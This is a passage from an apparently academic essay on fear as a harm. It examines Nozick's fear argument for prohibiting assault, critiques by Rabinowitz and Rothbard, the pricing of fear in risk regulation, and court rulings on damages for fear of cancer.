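Nozick also says that the argument fails if making attackers compensate their victims would be enough to leave people unafraid. He describes the choice of a person tempted to cross a boundary with a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch him and G his gain from the act. If they catch him, he loses the gain and pays three costs: compensation to the victim (C), the distress of arrest and trial (D), and the expense of finding and trying him (E). The act pays on average if

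p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

Suppose breaking an arm is worth $3,000 to an attacker, the compensation is $2,000, and the other two costs are $500 each. Suppose also that a ban adds a penalty equal to the harm, another $2,000.

| Chance of capture | Expected gain | Expected cost, compensation only | Expected cost, with penalty | What deters him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2,100 | $900 | $1,500 | Neither |
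| 40% | $1,800 | $1,200 | $2,000 | Only the penalty |
| 60% | $1,200 | $1,800 | $3,000 | Compensation is enough |

With these figures, the penalty changes the attacker's choice only if the chance of capture is between 37.5% and 50%. Below that range he attacks anyway, and above it he would not have attacked even without the ban. A heavier penalty would lower the bottom of the range. Nozick adds that people also fear punishment. An attacker's fear need be no more "global" than his victim's, so the prospect of prison may deter him more than the calculation suggests. Nozick grants that a ban does not guarantee security, and that people would still be afraid if forbidden assaults were frequent and unpredictable.

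Nozick is less sure whether people who grew up in a place where others committed certain assaults at random would live in terror or come to accept the risk as part of the background. He points out that this would be hard to find out, because their apprehension might show up only as a general tension, and it is difficult to measure how jumpy a whole population is. If people could learn to tolerate the assaults, the reason for banning them would not be "very deep", since it would rest on a fear that a different upbringing could remove. Studies of real communities are needed to show whether people do adapt to long-lasting danger.

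Even if people raised in a society that permitted assault could adapt to it, fear may still be a good, if shallow, reason for prohibiting assault. People who are afraid now did not grow up in that imaginary society, and repealing the ban would frighten them, even if a later generation might be calmer. Nozick also considers the possibility that a suitable environment could remove any particular fear, but that no environment could remove all fears at once.

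Fear can also count against a ban. If the law punished every boundary crossing, including accidents, even people with good intentions could not be sure of avoiding punishment, and Nozick thinks this would bring a great deal of insecurity into people's lives. For acts that people do not fear, he is willing to consider compensation afterwards if getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly. His examples include an owner who is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He admits that he has not found a precise principle for these cases.

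### Rabinowitz on the drowning girl and the sleeping victim

Nozick never responded to the many critics of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so replies on his behalf have to draw on what he had already written.

Rabinowitz argues that a libertarian can explain why assault is forbidden without appealing to fear. He describes a father, John, whose daughter is drowning. The safest way to save her is to throw her a rope that belongs to a fisherman, Sam, who wants $4,000 for its use. Rabinowitz takes it as settled in libertarian thought that John may not take the rope by force and pay its full value later.

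If Sam is in the right, general fear cannot be the reason. Rabinowitz imagines a rule that lets people use others' property in such emergencies if they pay full compensation. Few owners would worry much about it, and most people would be safer, because they might one day need a rope themselves.

Rabinowitz bases the prohibition on Nozick's more basic ideas that nobody is a resource for anyone else and that nobody may be sacrificed for another's benefit. He turns them into a "principle of productive exchange", which forbids using force to make one person serve another productively. One person serves another productively if the other ends up better off than he would have been if the first had never existed or had nothing to do with him. Under this principle, John may not take the rope, and an attacker who benefits from breaking someone's arm may not break it. Neither prohibition depends on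 whether the victims or the neighbours are afraid.

This objection succeeds against anyone who already accepts the libertarian view of the rope. But many people think that John may take it, and they still want to know why a rich man may not break people's arms even if he pays them. The fear argument gives them a reason that does not require siding with Sam. Nozick never claimed that fear was the only reason. He says that other considerations lead to the same conclusion, including the use of people as means and the possibility that some injuries are beyond compensation. The principle also forbids taking a car by force as firmly as it forbids breaking an arm, and fear helps explain why breaking an arm seems to concern everybody while taking a car seems to concern mainly the owner.

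Rabinowitz's other objection, which is more damaging to Nozick, is that the fear argument breaks a rule Nozick follows elsewhere in the book. There he judges each risky act on its own, as something one person does to another, and refuses to restrict a person because of what other people are doing. If Bob breaks Jim's arm and fully compensates him, the remaining fear comes from a system that lets thousands of people do the same. Bob did not create that system, and his one attack may have frightened nobody.

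Nozick asks whether his argument is "too utilitarian", and wonders how fear that a particular person did not produce can justify prohibiting that person's act. He answers that lawmakers should consider the effects of leaving an act unprohibited as well as the effects of the act itself. This answer has some force, because a permission applies to everyone, so anyone who decides whether to permit assault is already deciding what sort of system people will live under. Bob also did wrong by crossing Jim's boundary, and general fear determines only whether he should face a penalty in addition to compensating Jim.

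The answer still abandons the practice of judging each act on its own. Rabinowitz argues that Nozick has no compelling reason to judge risky acts this way, so a defender could give up the practice and keep the fear argument. But then it becomes harder to object to public rules that restrict individuals for the sake of a collective result. Rabinowitz thinks that such rules, together with democratic procedures for choosing who makes them, are the best way to deal with risk. To be consistent, Nozick would have to give up either the argument from fear or part of his case against such rules.

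Rabinowitz adds a case in which the victim feels no fear before or after the attack. A man who has always wanted to beat a defenceless person finds someone asleep and pummels him. The next morning, the attacker offers generous compensation and sincerely promises never to do it again. Rabinowitz is certain that Nozick would still allow the victim to punish him. Nozick could reply that a penalty reassures other people, who also have to sleep. Rabinowitz answers that this again makes the attacker's fate depend on how other people may behave.

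Like the Russian roulette in Bowen's story, the beating is wrong even if it frightens nobody. The fear argument therefore cannot explain how the attacker wronged the sleeping man, but it can explain why other people have their own reason to want him punished. Rabinowitz accepts this more modest role for the argument. He thinks that if people have a right to punish such attackers, general fear helps to explain why they would bother to use it. Few would bother to punish John for taking the rope, because what he did threatens nobody.

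### Rothbard on fear without a stopping point

Murray Rothbard, an American economist who believed that every state violates rights, published a critique of the book in 1977. In its later version, Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he argues that if one person's fear of another's risky activities can justify force, "any tyranny becomes justified". On that reasoning, the authorities could lock up everyone who belongs to a group with a high crime rate. They could also ban alcohol, because drunk people commit more crimes and drive more carelessly, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Rothbard thinks the only safeguard is a rule that nobody may use force against a person who is not directly engaged in an overt act of aggression.

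He adds, following the libertarian writer Roy Childs, that risk and fear are "purely subjective" and that nobody can measure them, so any cut-off point for acts that are too risky or too frightening would be arbitrary.

Rothbard criticizes a later stage of Nozick's theory, in which a powerful protection agency stops its rivals from using unreliable methods of justice against its clients. He does not discuss the man with the $2,000 promise. Both men would ban assault. Rothbard would forbid every violation of rights whatever the compensation, and he says he may not break into a house and smash the furniture just because he is ready to pay for it. But if there is no limit to the force that fear could justify, fear is a dangerous reason for banning assault, even though the ban is right.

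The requirement that an act must cross a boundary answers most of Rothbard's examples. A man who drinks at home crosses no one's boundary, and neither does a teenager who belongs to a group that other people fear, so general fear cannot be used against either of them. General fear supports penalizing a man who has broken someone's arm, but that is very different from locking up a man because he might break one. Rothbard's worry is much more serious where Nozick lets fear count against acts that only might lead to a boundary crossing, because nearly any act might.

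Some of the worry remains even for acts that do cross a boundary. If the people of a town were terrified of strangers brushing against their sleeves, and unwanted touching counted as a crossing, the fear argument would support penalties for careless walking on a busy pavement. Nozick mentions the view that some fears are too irrational for social policy to cater to, and says this view would be hard to defend for something like bodily harm. He gives no test for less reasonable fears, and without one a timid population could justify punishments that a calmer one would find absurd.

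Rothbard's complaint about subjectivity weakens Nozick's argument less than Rothbard supposes. If outsiders cannot know how much a person's fear is worth, nobody can calculate what the announcer owes, which is a reason to prohibit assault instead of pricing it. Nozick makes nearly the same point when he says that fear looks different in hindsight. Lawmakers need much less information to ban assault than to set a payment for it. They need to know only that people generally fear assault even when payment is certain, but do not have the same fear about a borrowed car.

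Rothbard could answer that supporters of Prohibition also had rough evidence, since drunk people did commit more crimes. Nozick has to rely on the boundary requirement to block that comparison. He takes the boundaries from his theory of individual rights, and he says in the preface that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of those rights.

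## Compensating people for fear and putting a price on it

Unlike Nozick's man with the $2,000 promise, people beside a busy road or an industrial estate often don't know whom to fear, because they are afraid of many risky acts at once, none of which would worry them by itself. Nozick raises this problem when he turns from assaults to acts that only might injure someone.

Suppose thirty firms each send a lorry of explosives through a village every day, and each firm gives every villager a one in ten million chance of dying this year. Villagers begin to worry only when their total risk rises above one in a million. The total is three in a million, so they worry. Yet no single firm caused the fear, since any one of them alone would have worried nobody. No firm can end it by stopping either, because the other twenty-nine would frighten the village just as much. A villager who wants compensation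 therefore cannot say which firms owe it or how much each owes.

Nozick thinks this kind of fear is a reason to prohibit the acts taken together, but that banning each one would be too strict, since ten firms could use the road without frightening anyone. Somebody would have to choose the ten, or tax the lorries until only ten firms found the trip worth making. Nozick is describing people who live without a government, so nobody has the authority to do either. He hopes some arrangement could emerge without a government, but admits that nobody has described one.

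A government deciding which risky acts to allow can also consider their benefits. In Nozick's example, it might allow mining or railways but forbid compulsory Russian roulette, even if the gun had enough chambers to make the game no more dangerous to a passer-by than the trains.

### Three rules for a risky act

Nozick lists three ways to treat an act that might cross someone's boundary. One is to ban it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. Another is to allow it as long as the person responsible compensates those he injures. The last is to allow it as long as he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, injured or not.

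Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 10,000 residents to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death this year, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1. If regulators value preventing a death at $10 million, the expected loss from the danger is $1 million, or $100 per resident. The $10 million figure means that people would typically pay about $100 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, not that anyone would agree to die for that amount. If each resident would also pay $50 to be free of worry about the plant, fear adds $500,000 to the loss.

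| Rule | If nobody dies | If one resident dies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the plant | The plant does not operate | Cannot happen |
| Pay only those injured | The plant pays nothing | The plant pays $10 million to the dead resident's estate |
| Pay everyone exposed | The plant pays $1.5 million | The plant pays $1.5 million |

The chance that nobody dies in a given year is about 90%. If the plant has to pay only those it injures, then in most years 10,000 people receive no compensation for their worry.

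Nozick finds it plausible to compensate everyone exposed to a risk if imposing the risk is itself a boundary crossing. He suggests that one reason it might be is that people know about the risk and fear it. This reason does not cover people who never hear about the danger, so someone who hid it would owe less than someone who disclosed it.

Nozick regards paying everyone put at risk as the fairest of the arrangements that allow risky acts, but also as hugely expensive to run, because somebody would have to work out how much risk each person had imposed on everyone else. Keeping central records and settling the balances every few months would help only a little. He therefore considers a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death because each would gain the same freedom. Nozick objects that a child who dies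 from such a risk never had the chance to use that freedom. An anxious adult also gets a poor bargain, because she has the same freedom as everyone else but suffers more from their use of it.

People can turn payment for exposure into payment for death, and the reverse. Residents who receive money for being exposed can pool it and pay the families of those who die. If the plant pays only for deaths, a resident can sell the right to the $10 million due if it kills him. A company that bought many such rights would pay him up to $100, the value of a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting. Nozick likes this idea because the resident can spend the $100 while he is alive, but could not enjoy compensation paid after his death. But the sale does not cover the $50 for his fear, because he has no claim for fear to sell.

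Paying only the injured also fails if the plant's owner cannot pay them. Nozick notes that some people who impose risks will have neither the funds nor the insurance to do so. Residents who suspect this of the owner have a further reason to worry.

### Precautions and tranquilizers

How much the plant owes also depends on what its victims do. Nozick tentatively assumes that victims take reasonable precautions, so an attacker who breaks someone's arm doesn't have to pay for the extra harm caused by leaving it unset. He also considers making the attacker pay for the whole loss, however careless the victim was. The attacker might then offer her money to take precautions, since they would reduce what he owes. Both rules give someone a reason to limit the damage, but the full-loss rule lets the victim demand payment before she does so.

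The assumption that victims act prudently is hard to apply to fear. A prudent resident might read the plant's safety report and find out what the siren means. If she does both and still worries, she has a good claim to the $50. If her neighbour throws the report away unread and imagines something far worse, the plant would owe him only what a prudent resident would have suffered. But prudence concerns what people do, and nobody can simply decide to stop being afraid. Someone with a broken arm can have it set, but a frightened person may have no comparable way to reduce the harm.

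In a footnote, Nozick asks whether someone who imposes a risk could give tranquilizers to everyone he exposes instead of paying them. He also asks whether people should have to tranquilize themselves, so that their fear is no concern of the person imposing the risk if they neglect to. He leaves both questions unanswered and refers readers to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase treated such conflicts as two-sided. A plant may harm residents by operating, but stopping it would harm its owner, so he asked which side could avoid the loss more cheaply.

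If a year's tranquilizers cost $5 per resident and spare each one $50 of worry, they are worth buying whoever pays, and the residents will buy them if the plant does not. But paying for them leaves the residents $50,000 poorer in total than if the plant had paid. The residents also bear any side effects, such as drowsiness or a slow response to the siren. If the harm from these is valued at more than $45 each, the tranquilizers are not worth buying, even if the plant pays.

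In another footnote, Nozick asks when the victim should judge whether a payment fully compensates her. He says that having her judge on the day she is paid encourages boundary crossings, "since time heals wounds". Fear probably fades faster than many injuries, so a resident who would have wanted $50 in the middle of the year might say, a year after the plant closed, that $10 would have been enough.

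### A price for a day of fear

A regulator deciding whether the plant needs a better filter cannot negotiate with 10,000 residents, so she usually compares the cost of the filter with the value of what it would prevent. In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Adler (2004) argues that this comparison should include fear and sets out how to measure it.

Regulators already put a price on minor symptoms such as headaches, coughs and nausea by predicting how many days of each symptom a rule would prevent and multiplying by a standard price per day. Adler proposes doing the same with fear-days. The price would come from contingent valuation, a method in which interviewers ask people how much they would pay for something that isn't bought and sold. If the interviews produced a price of $10 per fear-day and the filter saved each resident five fear-days a year, the 50,000 fear-days prevented each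 year would be worth $500,000.

A standard price values a day of worry the same for rich and poor residents, which asking them what they would pay does not. A poor resident may be able to spare only $10 to escape a worry that a rich one would pay $200 to escape, making the poor resident's worry look milder. But a single price also values a day of mild unease the same as a day of terror, unless the interviewers price several grades of fear.

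Counting fear can change the regulator's decision. Suppose the filter costs $1.3 million and removes both the danger and the worry. Preventing the expected deaths is worth $1 million, so the filter costs more than it saves unless she also counts the fear it removes, which raises the benefit to $1.5 million.

The $1.5 million may count some of the fear twice, though. Economists often estimate the value of preventing a death from surveys, and people's answers may already include worry, as the parents' £2,500 for removing the crates did. If $30 of each resident's $100 was for peace of mind, the danger accounts for only $70 and the worry for $50. The total for the town is then $1.2 million, and the regulator would reject the filter.

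### Paying more to avoid a dreaded death

If people include fear when they put a price on safety, they should pay more to avoid deaths they particularly dread. Some governments have assumed that they do. Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million in 2001 and doubled the figure for deaths from cancer. If the danger from the plant were cancer, the same rule would raise the expected loss from $1 million to $2 million.

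Economists have tested the idea with stated-preference surveys, which ask people to make choices or name prices in imagined situations. In *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues surveyed 500 people aged 50 to 74 in Sweden. The survey compared two cancers, pancreatic cancer and multiple myeloma, with road accidents, sudden cardiac arrest and ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Respondents valued avoiding a cancer death 26% to 76% more than avoiding a death on the road. That would raise the plant's $1 million to between $1.26 million and $1.76 million, which is less than the British rule gives.

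Dread may not explain the difference. Olofsson and colleagues found no premium for cancer over sudden cardiac arrest, which leaves almost no time for dread, and a larger premium for cancers that kill sooner after diagnosis. If people were paying to avoid months of waiting for death, they might be expected to pay more to avoid slower cancers, although those also leave the patient more time to live. The difference may instead arise because people set an unusually low value on avoiding road deaths. Wolff points out that drivers have some influence over what happens on a journey, whereas airline passengers depend entirely on others.

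Olofsson and colleagues also found that people would pay about 17% more if a measure removed a risk completely. Worry is a natural explanation, because residents can forget about a plant that has closed, but they still see one that has become half as dangerous.

Other surveys differ on whether a cancer premium exists. *All Cancers Are Not Created Equal*, a study of how survival prospects affect what people will pay, lists three papers that found one and three that found no significant difference. The results may differ partly because of how likely people think they are to survive the cancer in question. The study's economic model implies that people will pay less to avoid a cancer they are more likely to survive. To test this, the researchers presented two groups of Czech respondents, aged 45 to 60, with different chances of dying if they developed the disease.

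Delay also complicates the comparison. A car crash kills at once, whereas a chemical inhaled today may cause cancer in twenty years, and people may pay less to avoid a distant death. In a doctoral thesis, McDonald (2013) designed two stated-preference studies to separate the effect of delay from the effect of dreading cancer and being ill before death. A survey that does not separate them could find no premium for avoiding cancer even among people who dread it, because the effect of delay might offset the effect of dread.

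A cancer premium also measures a different fear from the residents' $50. Part of the premium is for patients' dread after diagnosis, which only the few who fall ill would suffer, while the $50 is for the worry of all 10,000 residents, nearly all of whom the plant will never make ill. A regulator could count both without double counting only if the people surveyed separated the two fears, and someone asked about "cancer" is likely to think of both.

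The wording of a survey can affect people's answers even more than the disease it asks about. According to *Fear Factor*, an article in Reason magazine, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his Harvard colleague Richard Zeckhauser found that students would pay four times as much to avoid a one in a million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer. If a similar story raised each resident's figure from $50 to $200, the cost of fear would rise from $500,000 to $2 million, though the plant would be no more dangerous. The story may have made the students more afraid, or it may only have led them to name a larger figure. Diaries of how often people lay awake would help researchers tell which.

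### When experts think the danger is imaginary

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine that they were in charge of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance contaminates the drinking water, and every resident believes it may explain the town's high cancer rate. Each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for a system to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have tested the substance and found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They cannot prove that it is harmless, but would stake their reputations on its being so. The reader, as director, has explained all this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

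Portney, who worked at the research institute Resources for the Future, asked readers whether removing the substance would benefit the town by $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between. He did not answer the question himself. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which gives $1 million. If the system's only purpose is to prevent cancer, the benefit is zero, because there is no cancer to prevent.

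The best answer is probably in between, because the residents want two things for their $1,000. They want to avoid cancer, which the system cannot help with if the experts are right, and they want to stop worrying, which it may well help with. The single figure does not show how much of the money is for each.

Suppose the residents in the chemical plant example have heard that their chance of dying is 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10 million. The expected loss from deaths falls from $1 million to $10,000. Their worry does not change, so the fear is still valued at $500,000, as long as the $50 is only for peace of mind. The total is $510,000, so the $1.3 million filter is no longer worth buying.

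Some people would leave out the $500,000 too, because they think government should not spend money on mistaken beliefs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people overreact to risks that arouse strong emotions, and that governments need ways to dampen the resulting demands and to overcome neglect of serious dangers. This is a good reason not to price the danger as if people's beliefs about it were correct, but a weaker reason to ignore the fear, since these residents, like the family beside the sand, still lose sleep.

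*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares a populist director, who judges the town's welfare by the residents' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who judges it by his own, and shows that both may pay to clean the water. The paternalistic director might do so, for example, because frightened residents buy bottled water or drive to a spring in the next valley, which are real costs to the town even if the tap water is safe.

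In Portney's other question, a factory put the substance in the water and someone has sued it. He asks whether a reader who chose $1 million as the benefit of treatment would also make the factory pay $1 million a year in damages. A reader can consistently refuse. Residents who pay for the treatment are spending their own money on something they want, and they are entitled to do so even if they are wrong about the water. Making the factory pay requires a reason to hold it responsible for a fear that ten experts consider groundless.

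Nozick's assumption about prudent victims suggests a compromise, whether or not courts would adopt it. The factory could owe the residents for their fear up to the day the experts report, because until then even a prudent person would have worried. After that, it would owe them only for the fear a prudent person would still feel. That amount depends on whether a prudent person would believe the experts, and people whom officials have misled before may have good reason not to.

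### Would reassurance be cheaper?

If the residents near the chemical plant are afraid because they have heard the wrong figure, the obvious remedy is to tell them the right one. Letters and public meetings that cost $100,000 would be worth the money if they removed more than a fifth of the fear, which is valued at $500,000. This reassurance is honest only if the danger is as small as the letters say. If the risk really is 1 in 100,000, accurate letters might calm some residents and alarm others who had never thought about the plant.

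Wolff thinks such campaigns are expensive and rarely more than marginally effective, because people distrust nearly everyone who might run them. If the letters removed only 5% of the fear, the town would have spent $100,000 to prevent $25,000 worth of it. Wolff suggests that the cheapest way to reduce public anxiety might be to spend huge amounts on "almost useless safety devices", such as the life-jackets on airliners and the whistles that come with them.

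With the plant's figures, a $300,000 filter that did almost nothing but ended everyone's worry would be better value than the letters. It would end the worry only while residents believed it worked, so an owner who knew otherwise would have to deceive them or let them deceive themselves. This approach might not work in Happyville, because people who disbelieve officials about the water may also disbelieve them about the new treatment system.

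Wolff applies the same reasoning to rail safety in Britain. In a survey he cites, about 1,000 people estimated how many passengers die in train accidents each year. The average answer, leaving out the most extreme ones, was 99, but the real number was about six. One proposed system to stop trains running through red lights would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million for each passenger's life saved. The same money could have saved many more lives on the roads, where about 3,500 people a year were dying. Critics call such spending irrational. Wolff replies that it is irrational only if the sole aim is to save lives, and that their argument is not decisive if part of the aim is to make people feel safe. He takes no view on whether that should be part of the aim.

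Measures meant to reassure the public can also be dangerous. After a derailment at Hatfield killed four people in 2000, the railways imposed speed limits across the network while they checked the rails. Trains became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, and Wolff cites an estimate that up to five more people died on the roads in the first month. At £1 million a life, five deaths would cost £5 million, and anyone who defends the speed limits as reassurance would have to include that in their cost.

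Reassuring the residents might not eliminate the $50, because some of it may reflect anger. Wolff separates fear of a danger from outrage at its cause. He imagines house fires started by rats gnawing a wire, by a careless electrician and by an arsonist. The deaths are equally gruesome, but people blame the arsonist and not the rats. A resident who thinks the plant's owner cut corners may want the filter even after she accepts that her own risk is tiny. Prosecuting the owner might satisfy her more than a meeting with a toxicologist.

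Counting fear also affects who gets protection. Wolff observes that some people are neurotic and others oblivious, so a policy that tried to reduce total fear might deal with a small risk to nervous people before a larger risk to people who are calm. Suppose there is only enough money for one filter, and a second plant exposes 10,000 placid people to a risk that is 20% higher. The danger there is valued at $1.2 million and the fear at nothing, so the filter goes to the nervous town, where the total is $1.5 million. On average, this choice leads to one more death every fifty years and spares 10,000 people their worry throughout that time.

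## When courts award damages for fear

A judge usually has to decide whether a defendant who denies liability owes money to one frightened person. A regulator choosing a filter can add up the worry of 10,000 people without deciding whether any one of them deserves money.

In common law countries such as England and the United States, a person can sue for assault because they expected to be hit, even if they were never touched. A man who swings a fist at a stranger and misses has committed an assault if the stranger saw the blow coming, and the stranger doesn't need to prove any injury. Lawyers call this expectation apprehension. It is not quite the same as fear, since a victim who calmly ducks has a claim just as one who freezes in terror does. Rabinowitz's sleeping victim, who expected nothing, suffered a battery, the wrong of striking someone, but no assault.

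Assault covers few fears about risk, because the attacker must act intentionally and the blow must seem imminent. Nozick's man, who hears that somebody may break his arm in the next month, would struggle to show that the blow was imminent when he heard this. The neighbour with the crates never meant anything to explode, so a family like the one beside his shed would normally have to sue for negligence, which has a much stricter rule.

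### No damage, no claim

Negligence is the usual claim against someone whose carelessness caused harm. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, set out what a claimant has to prove: the defendant owed her a duty of care, he broke it, she suffered harm, and his carelessness caused the harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody owes the pedestrians no damages. Adar and Perry want to abolish the harm requirement, partly because they think exposing someone to an unreasonable risk wrongs that person even if no harm follows. Under their proposal, people living near a hazard could ask a judge to order it removed without proving that anyone had lost sleep over it.

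Courts still require claimants to show harm, so lawyers for people who escaped injury often argue that the danger caused some other harm, such as distress. American courts disagree about when to accept this argument. Adar and Perry report that some award damages for distress only if the claimant also suffered a physical injury. A larger number also accept claimants who were in the "zone of danger", meaning that the defendant physically endangered them without injuring them. The most generous courts look at whether the distress was foreseeable.

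### The snowmen of Grand Central

Michael Buckley repaired pipes in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal in New York. For three years, he spent about an hour each working day removing insulation containing asbestos. He and his colleagues were so covered in white dust that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central". He learned what the dust was at a class on asbestos in 1987. His experts put his added risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease at between 1% and 5%. Check-ups found nothing wrong with him. He sued the railway for his fear under a federal law that lets railway workers claim for an "injury" caused by their employer's negligence.

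In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Buckley could recover nothing for distress until he had symptoms, even though the railway had admitted negligence. The court had already allowed railway workers to claim for distress if they suffered a "physical impact" or were in immediate danger of one. Justice Breyer, writing for seven of the nine judges, took this to cover events like car crashes, gas explosions and a train narrowly missing someone, but not contact with dust that might cause a disease many years later. A worker exposed to such dust who had no symptoms therefore could not recover damages even for ten years of worry about cancer.

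Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, thought the dust was a physical impact but rejected the fear claim because Buckley had no objective evidence of severe distress. The trial judge had pointed out that Buckley kept working with insulation when he could have transferred, and kept smoking against his doctors' advice. Breyer thought such evidence was only indirectly related to how distressed Buckley was, and he was right, since plenty of smokers dread cancer.

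Six former employees of another railway did better because they already had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that causes breathlessness, coughing and fatigue. They claimed for their fear of cancer as part of their pain and suffering. The jury heard that about one in ten people with asbestosis dies of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen. Smokers with asbestosis also had a 39% risk of dying of lung cancer, and five of the six men had smoked. In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the men could recover for this fear if it was "genuine and serious", even if cancer was unlikely.

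Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion this time, relied partly on old cases about dog bites. Courts had long awarded damages for the wound and also for the fear that it would lead to rabies or tetanus. In an 1883 case, the judge wrote that a bite raises "the ghost of hydrophobia", an old name for rabies, for the rest of the victim's life.

The federal government, supporting the railway, argued that the men should wait. If they developed cancer, they could sue again and recover for their suffering then. Ginsburg replied that this would deny compensation to anyone who feared cancer for the rest of his life but never developed it. On her reasoning, the fear is a loss that has already happened, whether or not cancer follows.

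The railway also argued that asbestosis does not cause cancer, so fear of cancer could not be part of the suffering from asbestosis. But under the rule the U.S. Supreme Court applied, someone who negligently injures another person's body must also pay for distress caused by the same conduct. Breathing the dust had caused both the workers' scarring and their risk of cancer. Buckley's fear also came from breathing dust, but he had no scarring, and so no bodily injury to support a claim for that fear.

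An injury is poor evidence that someone is afraid. One of the six men did not testify to any concern about cancer, and another said he was more afraid of becoming short of breath. The jury awarded each man between $770,000 and $1.2 million in total, before deductions. Nobody can tell how much of this was for fear, because the railway never asked the jury to report that amount separately.

Breyer, who dissented on this point, would have limited damages to fear that significantly harmed a person's ability to carry on with everyday life and work. His test is close to Feinberg's idea of a setback to interests, and it has the same difficulty with a mother who is miserable for a year but never misses a day's work.

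### Scars without symptoms

English judges have had to decide whether a harmless bodily change can support a claim for fear. Pleural plaques are patches of thickening on the membrane that covers the lungs. They usually cause no symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they show that a person has breathed a lot of asbestos. Someone who learns of having them also learns of a roughly 5% risk of a serious asbestos disease.

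From the 1980s, courts added the plaques, the risk of future illness and the anxiety together and treated the total as an injury. According to *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited*, a guide to the litigation by the law firm Pinsent Masons, claimants received between £12,500 and £20,000 in final settlement. They could instead take £5,000 to £7,000 and keep the right to claim again if they fell ill. Insurers challenged the practice with ten test cases in 2005. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously ended it in Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co. Lord Scott concluded that "nought plus nought plus nought equals nought", because none of the three was damage in its own right.

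Fordham (2008), in *Risk and Anxiety*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that Lord Scott's arithmetic could be said to assume what he had to prove. A loss too slight to support a claim alone is not necessarily worth nothing, and the claimants argued that several such losses could together support one. The effects on the parents' sleep, their plans and the grandmother's visit might each be too slight to sue over, yet together they made for a bad year.

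Fordham still thinks the ruling was "right, if not kind". She argues that the plaques could not support the claim even if they counted as an injury, because the men feared mesothelioma and other diseases that plaques do not cause. American judges rejected nearly the same argument about asbestosis, so the stronger reason for the English result is that the plaques were harmless.

She also discusses an objection from another legal scholar, Sarah Green, that paying men with plaques would favour them over colleagues who breathed the same dust without developing any. Fordham replies that a diagnosis matters because the doctor who mentions the plaques will also mention mesothelioma, while a colleague with a clear scan can still hope that he escaped. If fear is the harm, the two men are in different positions even if their lungs are equally healthy.

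### A disease more likely than not

California's highest court had already decided that fear could be an injury in a healthy person. In 1967, Firestone began sending waste from its tyre factory near Salinas to a landfill that did not accept liquids or solvents, after promising to send none. It adopted a written policy on handling such waste in 1977, but a production manager sent by headquarters to make the factory more profitable objected to the cost and stopped following the policy. In 1984, two couples living next to the landfill discovered toxic chemicals in their wells, including benzene and vinyl chloride, which cause cancer.

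None of the four had cancer, and the experts at the trial said that nobody could quantify their risk. The trial judge awarded them $800,000 for a lifelong fear of cancer, and separate sums for psychiatric illness, medical check-ups and the disruption to their lives. Firestone appealed, and groups representing manufacturers and insurers urged the court to reject every claim for fear from people without a physical injury.

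In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993), the Supreme Court of California refused to require a physical injury before awarding damages for fear. Justice Baxter, writing for the majority, called physical injury a "hopelessly imprecise screening device" because requiring it allows claims for any fear that comes with even a trivial injury but bars claims for serious fear without one. The requirement also encourages claimants to exaggerate headaches, nausea and lost sleep to show a physical injury.

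Baxter replaced it with another demanding test. A healthy person can recover for fear of cancer only if she knows, from reliable medical or scientific opinion, that she is more likely than not to develop it because of the exposure. Someone with a 51% chance of cancer can therefore claim for her fear, but someone with a 49% chance cannot. Baxter accepted that fear below this threshold could be reasonable, writing that he would be "very hard pressed" to find that a person with a 20% or 30% chance of cancer could not reasonably fear it.

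The court made an exception for defendants who act with "oppression, fraud, or malice", and judged that Firestone's conduct qualified. A claimant who proves such conduct does not have to show that she will probably get cancer, only that her fear is serious, genuine and reasonable and that her actual risk is significant. But the malice of a factory manager she has never met does not change how often she lies awake. The exception therefore makes sense only if her fear is a harm even when the defendant is merely careless, and the court had other reasons for denying damages to most frightened people.

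Justice George of the Supreme Court of California agreed that the couples could recover because Firestone's misconduct was so serious. But he objected to denying the same payment to people whose water a company had contaminated through ordinary negligence.

The Supreme Court of California also said that a court could reduce a claimant's award if her smoking was negligent and explained part of her fear of cancer. This rule resembles Nozick's assumption that victims take reasonable precautions.

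### When worry becomes an illness

English courts award damages for distress without physical injury if it has become a recognised psychiatric illness. This rule helped people who feared Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. Between 1959 and 1985, about 2,000 British children who were not growing normally received growth hormone from dead bodies, and some of it carried CJD. In 1996, The Independent reported, Mr Justice Morland ruled that the Department of Health had been negligent in not heeding a 1977 warning from the scientist Alan Dickinson.

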